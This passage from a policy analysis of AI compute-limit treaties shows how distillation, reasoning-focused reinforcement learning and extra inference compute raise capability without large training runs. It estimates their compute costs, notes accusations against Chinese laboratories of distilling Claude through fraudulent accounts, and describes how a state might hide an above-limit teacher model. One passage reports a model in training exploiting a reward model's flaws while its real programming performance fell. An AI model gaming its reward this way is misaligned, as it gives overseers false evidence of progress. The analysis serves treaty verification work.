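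The benefit may also extend beyond the main subjects of the copied material. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports internal research in which a distilled student could help with dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures for this.

### Why a laggard can jump

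Distillation helps a model more the further it is behind the model it copies. A laboratory that is a year behind can close much of the gap with a few weeks of fine-tuning, but the leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run so far was 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach the same capability with less compute, but not to reach higher capabilities. As a rough check, if a rival's model is better than every model the rival could have copied, distillation alone can't explain the gain, although the rival could have distilled first and then added reinforcement learning.

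Under a treaty, models trained before the cap would be good teachers for distillation. A developer that distils a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could get close to that model's capabilities much sooner than the 12 months it would need with software progress alone, at 10× a year.

A company that learns from the leaders what works can also skip many experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at another, MiniMax. The rest included spending on trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with followers needing fewer experiments, but it falls to about 12% when the company's video models are excluded, and three companies are too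 few to show a pattern.

Refusing to copy stronger models may slow a developer's progress. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and had found new ways to hide it. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had extended the accusation to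 seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
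| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | none | no count; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic says that several of these laboratories got Claude to write out its reasoning and turned the transcripts into training data. It also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies.

Google and xAI had made similar complaints, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that describes distillation as the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. The advisory also says that DeepSeek's claim to have trained R1 with trivial computing power is false because of its distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).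 At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

China called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, said the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, so they have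 an interest in the matter.

Outsiders have confirmed that some developers train their models on stronger models' output. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples and training a Qwen model on them. Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. These uses were disclosed openly and were often small in scale. Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged secret campaigns.

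The counts in the table, even if accurate, don't measure how much the laboratories gained. The s1 team got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges could have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. Measuring the gain would require comparing models trained with and without the copied text, and no accuser has published such a comparison. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and architectures also contributed.

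Anthropic complains that observers mistook the laboratories' rapid progress for proof that innovation can get around American limits on chip exports. A treaty party could instead mistake capabilities copied from a stronger model for the product of a hidden cluster.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so the alleged campaigns would break their terms of service. Using false identities or stolen credentials may also be a crime, although distillation is not illegal in itself. A compute limit does not prohibit any of this, so a laboratory could use fraudulent accounts to copy a rival's model, train its own model on the outputs with 10^23 FLOP and stay well below a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

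### Counting the teacher's compute

Generating data with a teacher model can take more compute than training the student on it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Suppose a developer uses a teacher with 100 billion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, then keeps the best trillion. Generation takes 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on the trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^23. If the limit covers only the student's training, the developer has used about an eighth of the MIRI draft's ceiling. Under the European Commission's method, which also counts the compute used to generate private data, the total is 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the ceiling.

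When another company owns the teacher model, the teacher generates its outputs on that company's chips, and the student's developer has no record of the computation except a bill. The compute involved may be modest. If each exchange generated 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total about 3 × 10^11 tokens, which a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate.

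Training the teacher usually takes far more compute. Epoch AI points out that most estimates of software progress leave this compute out, so they count a gain that came from the teacher as an efficiency gain by the student's developer. The Commission also leaves it out. If the parties to a treaty counted it in full, any student of a pre-treaty model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would be over the limit from the start, however small the student. If one teacher had ten students, the parties would also have to decide whether to count all of the teacher's training compute toward each student or only a tenth.

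But if the teacher's compute isn't counted, a state could cheat by secretly training a large teacher above the limit, never releasing it, and using it to teach a student within the limit. The student's code and chip records would pass inspection, but its training text would point to a teacher, since some model must have written it. Inspectors could accept distillation as an innocent explanation only once they knew which model wrote the text and how much compute its developer had used.

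## Gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

A developer with no stronger model to copy can instead use reinforcement learning to train its own model on reasoning problems that a program can mark. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The method can raise mathematics and programming scores steeply within days, and it has often taken only a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training. But that fraction has grown fast, and a large enough reinforcement learning phase can exceed a compute limit on its own.

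### One round of practice

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3. The algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats one short loop:

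1. The program picks a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics.
2. The model writes 16 answers to it, each with its reasoning. They differ because the program picks each token partly at random.
3. The program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final number with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. It also rewards answers that keep to the required format.
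4. It compares each score with the average of the group.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less so.

The comparison in step 4 is a simple formula:

a = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is an answer's score and a is its advantage, which sets how strongly the program pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.58, so a right answer moves the model more when right answers are rare. The algorithm also caps how far one batch can move the model and penalises drift from an earlier copy of it.

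An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected score with a second model about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and compute.

If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none scores above or below the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A group of 16 contains at least one right answer only 15% of the time if the model's success rate on the question is 1%, but 93% of the time if it is 15.6%. This is why, as Epoch AI points out, reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already good. A laboratory with a poor pre-trained model can't use the method to quickly take the lead.

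Reinforcement learning turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero and raised its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This phase of training used no worked solutions. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. However, DeepSeek's pre-training data had contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model did not have to learn every way of reasoning from reinforcement learning.

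### Why mathematics and code improve most

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, and work in mathematics and programming is very easy to score. Essays have no single correct answer to check against. A developer can train a reward model to grade them, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's flaws. In one DeepSeek run, the score from the reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. In software engineering, testing a change to a large program takes so long that it slows every round of training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 improved little on them over DeepSeek-V3.

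Guo and colleagues' results at successive stages of training show how far the gains spread. For the final R1, DeepSeek briefly fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on readable examples of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It then fine-tuned the model further and ended with a phase of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers users would like.

| Test | Before and after reasoning phase (%) | Before and after last phase (%) |
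|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 58.0 → 73.9 | 77.3 → 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 39.6 → 44.6 | 45.6 → 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers to general requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
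| Arena-Hard (preferred answers to difficult requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning training considerably improves reasoning but has limited effect on how much users prefer the model's answers. The mathematics results clearly show this contrast, but the score on AlpacaEval, a preference test, rose by 5.7 points in the reasoning phase. They call that gain marginal, though the programming and science scores in the table rose by about as much. Some of the mathematics gain also recovered earlier performance, since R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% on AIME before DeepSeek started again with the readable examples. The last phase gives stronger evidence that models improve at whatever the developer rewards. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps of that phase, and scores on the two preference tests rose by 25 and 17 points while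 mathematics scores hardly changed.

If a rival's scores leap in mathematics and programming contests but change little in writing, an observer has some reason to suspect reinforcement learning. The pattern was probably clearer in 2025 than it is now. Epoch AI says that much of the effort since the first reasoning models has gone into new subjects. A laboratory that has bought training environments for office work could improve sharply at that instead. Targeted pre-training data can produce a similar pattern, so uneven gains alone aren't enough to identify the method.

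### What R1's reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek at first published no compute figure for this phase. Soon after R1's release in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated one by counting the tokens that the model must have generated. Its analyst read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens off the charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of questions and answers per step, so the estimate borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each from DeepSeek's earlier work:

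8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. For each of these, Epoch AI allowed 4 FLOP to generate a token instead of the usual 2, because DeepSeek-V3's way of looking back over a long text is unusually heavy on arithmetic. Working out the parameter changes adds the usual 4, which makes 8 in all:

2.1 × 10^12 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

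That is about a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI warned that the largest uncertainty in the calculation was the assumed batch size of 65,536 answers per step (1,024 × 64).

A later version of DeepSeek's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows that the batch was far smaller, with 32 questions and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step, over 10,400 steps. With those numbers and the same 4,000 tokens per answer, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate.

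The preprint also reports that R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. By Epoch AI's count, pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours. If the chips worked as efficiently in both phases, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twenty times the figure from the batch size. Longer answers explain at most part of this gap, because even an average of 8,000 tokens would only double the lower figure. The chips probably spent most of the time waiting, since a model writes an answer one token at a time and a batch isn't finished until its longest answer is.

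Epoch AI's original figure is too high on either count. At the peak speed Epoch assumed for an H800, 101,000 chip-hours would yield at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and no real run gets near that speed.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Share of pre-training | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed batch (Epoch AI) | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% | Six times the post-training ceiling |
| Disclosed batch, 4,000 tokens per answer | 6 × 10^21 | 0.2% | Too small to need reporting |
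| Disclosed chip-hours, at pre-training efficiency | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4% | Just over the post-training ceiling |

Under the draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the same phase could be a serious breach, a borderline one, or too small to report. An outsider with only the published paper of January 2025 would have judged it a serious breach. The later numbers are DeepSeek's own and unaudited, but both halves of its disclosure at least indicate that the phase was cheap. With the later stages of R1 included, DeepSeek counts 147,000 chip-hours, excluding trial runs on smaller models. That would cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

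Much smaller runs can be useful too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects the costs of several, including DeepScaleR, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to a small model distilled from R1. They reported using 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, costing about $4,500. Even at an A100's peak speed, this is only 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

### A stronger model from less training compute

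OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it very likely took less compute to train. An observer who assumed that a laboratory's stronger model must have had the larger training run would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

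OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the claim that GPT-5 took less is an informed judgement. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both ranges are 10th to 90th percentile). It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation, these figures imply between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Pairing the two low values and the two high values slightly overstates the spread, but the uncertainty is still several-fold.

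Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in where compute improved performance most. Until the autumn of 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

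The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies from test to test. It fits the earlier case of o1, which did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes that improvement to a new training method rather than to much more training compute.

OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models make every experiment slower and more expensive, and it was under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's smaller models were ahead in programming. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

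All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A limit on each training run would not cover that increase, but a cap on chips or chip-hours might.

A developer can switch to reasoning training only once. In 2024 or 2025, the switch could explain a sudden capability gain by almost any developer. One that already trains this way needs a larger reinforcement learning phase or a better training method to make a similar gain.

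### Returns to a larger phase

Researchers have only begun to measure how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

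R₀ is the share solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that training approaches. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning alone, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and s sets the steepness. If s is 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the possible gain, and ten times C_mid gives 91%. A laboratory that crosses this range between two models will seem to have made a sudden leap. If its reinforcement learning compute grew from 0.1% of its pre-training compute to 10%, its total training compute rose by only about a tenth.

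Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that recipes differ in their ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. No amount of compute would have taken the old recipe to 61%, so this improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain near the new ceiling. An observer therefore could not use the old recipe's curve to estimate the compute the rival used to reach that level.

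Other studies support a more limited kind of prediction. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters learning mathematics, and the law predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to play two video games and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. The predictions worked when they rated the networks against one another, as in chess, but not when they used average game scores. They argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment. Nobody has a reinforcement learning equivalent of the pre-training curve that would let a treaty inspector work out how much compute a rival had used for it.

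The best-known estimate for the largest models comes from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both of which plot AIME scores against compute over a hundredfold range. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

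Ord found the same slope in a chart for o3, o1's successor, on which a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. Comparing the finished models, he estimated that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, which is the ratio his slopes imply. He adds that most of the benefit of reasoning training has come from making longer answers useful, and longer answers use more compute.

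Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are limited. He took his slopes from a few points on charts with the compute figures removed, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better algorithms could also have changed the slope. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a tiny part of training costs, and developers have since built better and more varied practice tasks.

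The objection about the axes is the weaker one, because Ord also found a version of the o1 charts that labels the relative amounts of compute. But nearly all his evidence comes from one company's models, and his training curves come from a single mathematics competition. I would trust the figure of 10,000 for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, but I wouldn't assume it holds for a rival in 2026. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task at all by working longer, doing so is often the more efficient way to improve.

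Ord's slope gives a rough idea of what a developer could gain within a limit. In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15 points on AIME. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and another 1% of that, 8 × 10^21, for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold would bring the total to 8.8 × 10^23, still below the MIRI draft's main ceiling of 10^24. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 1.6 × 10^24, which is over the ceiling. So a developer that already does some reinforcement learning has room for about one tenfold increase, which would add perhaps 15 points, or 30 if modern recipes are twice as effective. A 50-point rise would mean that something else had contributed.

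### When the phase itself breaks the limit

Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because it started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training figure, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training figure, which is 5.5 times as much.

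Some developers may already use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had done so, but Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point. Leading developers seldom publish the split. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports on research by Epoch AI, puts typical reasoning phases in 2025 at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP for this phase and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10^20, although the term "reasoning training" is loose and may include ordinary fine-tuning.

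Compute for this kind of post-training has grown quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months, though Epoch expected that pace to end within about a year. At that rate, a phase that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months. Anyone who offers reinforcement learning as an innocent explanation therefore needs to know how large the phase was, and an old figure for the same laboratory may be badly out of date.

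Whether a phase is legal also depends on which amounts of training compute the parties add together. For example, two developers might work under ceilings like those in the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 10^23 for post-training. One takes a published pre-treaty model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and puts it through three phases of reinforcement learning, each using 8 × 10^22. The other pre-trains a new model with 9.5 × 10^23 and adds one phase of the same size.

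| What the parties count | Old model, three phases | New model, one phase |
|---|---|---|
| Each phase separately, against 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 each: legal | 8 × 10^22: legal |
| All post-training together, against 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23: breach | 8 × 10^22: legal |
| Pre-training and all post-training, against 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24: breach | 1.03 × 10^24: breach |

If the parties count each training phase separately, a developer can train a model indefinitely by stopping and restarting. Counting all phases together prevents this, but it also bans any further training of a pre-treaty model that already exceeds the ceiling, including a short fine-tuning run that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A separate cumulative allowance for post-training old models would avoid both problems. For new models, the parties could add the compute from every later phase to the pre-training total. Either rule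 would require a record of each model's ancestry, because one company may publish a model, a second may train it further and a third may then train the second company's version.

They would also have to decide whether generating the practice answers counts as training. In Epoch AI's formula for R1, generation accounts for half of the 8 FLOP per parameter and token, so a developer that counted only the parameter updates would halve its total. The two steps can also run on different machines. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one group of chips generates answers while another updates the model. The European Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, would include both groups.

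Whether a limit counts chip-hours or FLOP matters more for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because chips spend much of their time waiting when they generate long answers. Based on DeepSeek's disclosed numbers, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many chip-hours as pre-training but perhaps only 0.2% as many FLOP. A developer could use up a large part of a chip-hour allowance on reinforcement learning while adding little to its FLOP count.

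## Gains from spending more compute on each answer

A finished model can score higher without any change to its parameters if the developer lets it do more computation on each question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many separate attempts from which a program picks one. Neither method uses training compute. o1 gained 60 points on AIME with 100 times the inference-time compute, and Ord finds that a gain of this size from such an increase is fairly common for other models and reasoning tests. A developer with enough chips can increase inference-time compute overnight, and an outsider who sees only the scores may suspect a covert training run.

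### Longer reasoning

A model does about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates, however hard the question is, so it can do more work on a hard question only by writing more tokens. It reads the intermediate results it has already written when predicting each new token, so it can carry out a long calculation in small steps, check the result and go back if something looks wrong. With 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3, a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP and a 50,000-token answer takes a hundred times as much.

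Returns shrink as answers get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four improved across the range, but past a certain point each tenfold increase helped less. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance levelled off as runs got longer.

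A model can also replace a good answer with a worse one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models could submit answers repeatedly, this happened most on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

### Many attempts

A developer can also have the finished model answer the same question many times, as GRPO does in training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

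1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 100, this is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The model therefore has about an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer, using 100 times the compute of a single attempt.

Real attempts do worse than this because they come from the same parameters and tend to share the same mistakes. Suppose a model averages 2% on a test because it has a 20% chance on a tenth of the questions and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts will solve nearly all of that tenth and nothing else, for a score of about 10%, instead of the 87% expected if it had a 2% chance on every question.

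*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small Llama model on competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The model solved 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and 98.44% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have reached 99.9% after 400 attempts, but the hardest problems take far more attempts than the average suggests.

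### Picking out the right answer

When each answer has a 2% chance of being right, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one right answer. A perfect checker would find it, so the model would score 87%. Without a checker, the user might as well pick an answer at random, and the score would stay at 2%.

Most checkers fall in between. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) and language models acting as judges both pass some wrong answers. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts at p = 2%, about 2 right answers and 5 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right only 29% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones would pass, so the score would stay at 29% however many chips the developer added.

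A developer without a checker can take the most common answer, but this fails when the right answer is rare. In *Large Language Monkeys*, this kind of voting and scoring by a reward model both stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Letting models submit answers repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it.

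Making many attempts at each problem helps most in programming, formal proofs and hacking exercises, where a program can verify success. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks of this kind, so if a rival improves only on them, an observer can't tell whether it used many attempts or reinforcement learning.

### Scores against budget in 2026

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. They counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right.

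| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

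The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect how much compute testers already allow. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, when models got no feedback, at least 92% of failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would not have helped those runs.

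Splitting a fixed budget into ten runs, and counting a question as solved if any run solved it, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse because each run became too short to make progress.

Performance on hacking tasks improves more steadily with extra compute. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests, run with the security company Irregular, that gave models unusually large token budgets. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average, so the price is no obstacle for a state.

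ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, publishes costs alongside scores. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the highest effort setting, up from 88.3% at a lower one. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 97.5% at both settings.

### Ord's split between training and inference

Reasoning models improved through training and through longer answers at the same time. To separate the two effects, Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from which Anthropic probably developed it. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths. The older model's score was slightly below the line, and he took that gap as the effect of training with answer length held fixed. He attributed the rest of the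 gain to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had found a roughly even split between training and inference for the same two models. It compared the older model with the newer one with extended thinking switched off, and attributed the whole difference to training. But even then, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, and Ord's method attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to inference. Epoch AI also measured compute-equivalent gain, whereas Ord counted points, so their shares need not match.

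Both results depend on one pair of models whose relationship Anthropic has not specified. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two releases, Ord's estimate for reasoning training is too high. A straight line also fits badly near 0% and 100%, and Ord accepts that this inflates the 92% for the mock AIME. He still expects longer answers to account for most of the gain under any reasonable curve.

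A more basic difficulty is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of a long answer. Ord's data don't include a score for the older model writing 30 times as many tokens. If it had gained only 5 points on MATH level 5 from the extra tokens, because it soon started repeating itself, training would account for 29 of the 34 points at the larger token budget, compared with 6 at the smaller one. Both figures would be correct, because most of the gain needs the training and the extra tokens together. Any split between them is therefore partly a matter of convention.

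Ord found that a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps 1% of pre-training compute, can make it worthwhile to generate answers 30 times as long. A developer that adds this training and lengthens answers between two releases can make a large jump in capability without breaking the limit on training compute.

### Tokens, time and money

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs at later retail prices:

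| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The model was the same in both columns. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both, so the extra 12 points came from making more attempts. Total tokens rose 170-fold but time rose only 11-fold, because many chips can work on separate attempts at once. An outsider who timed a rival's answers would have greatly underestimated the extra compute. Longer reasoning is easier to detect by timing, since each token can be generated only after the one before it.

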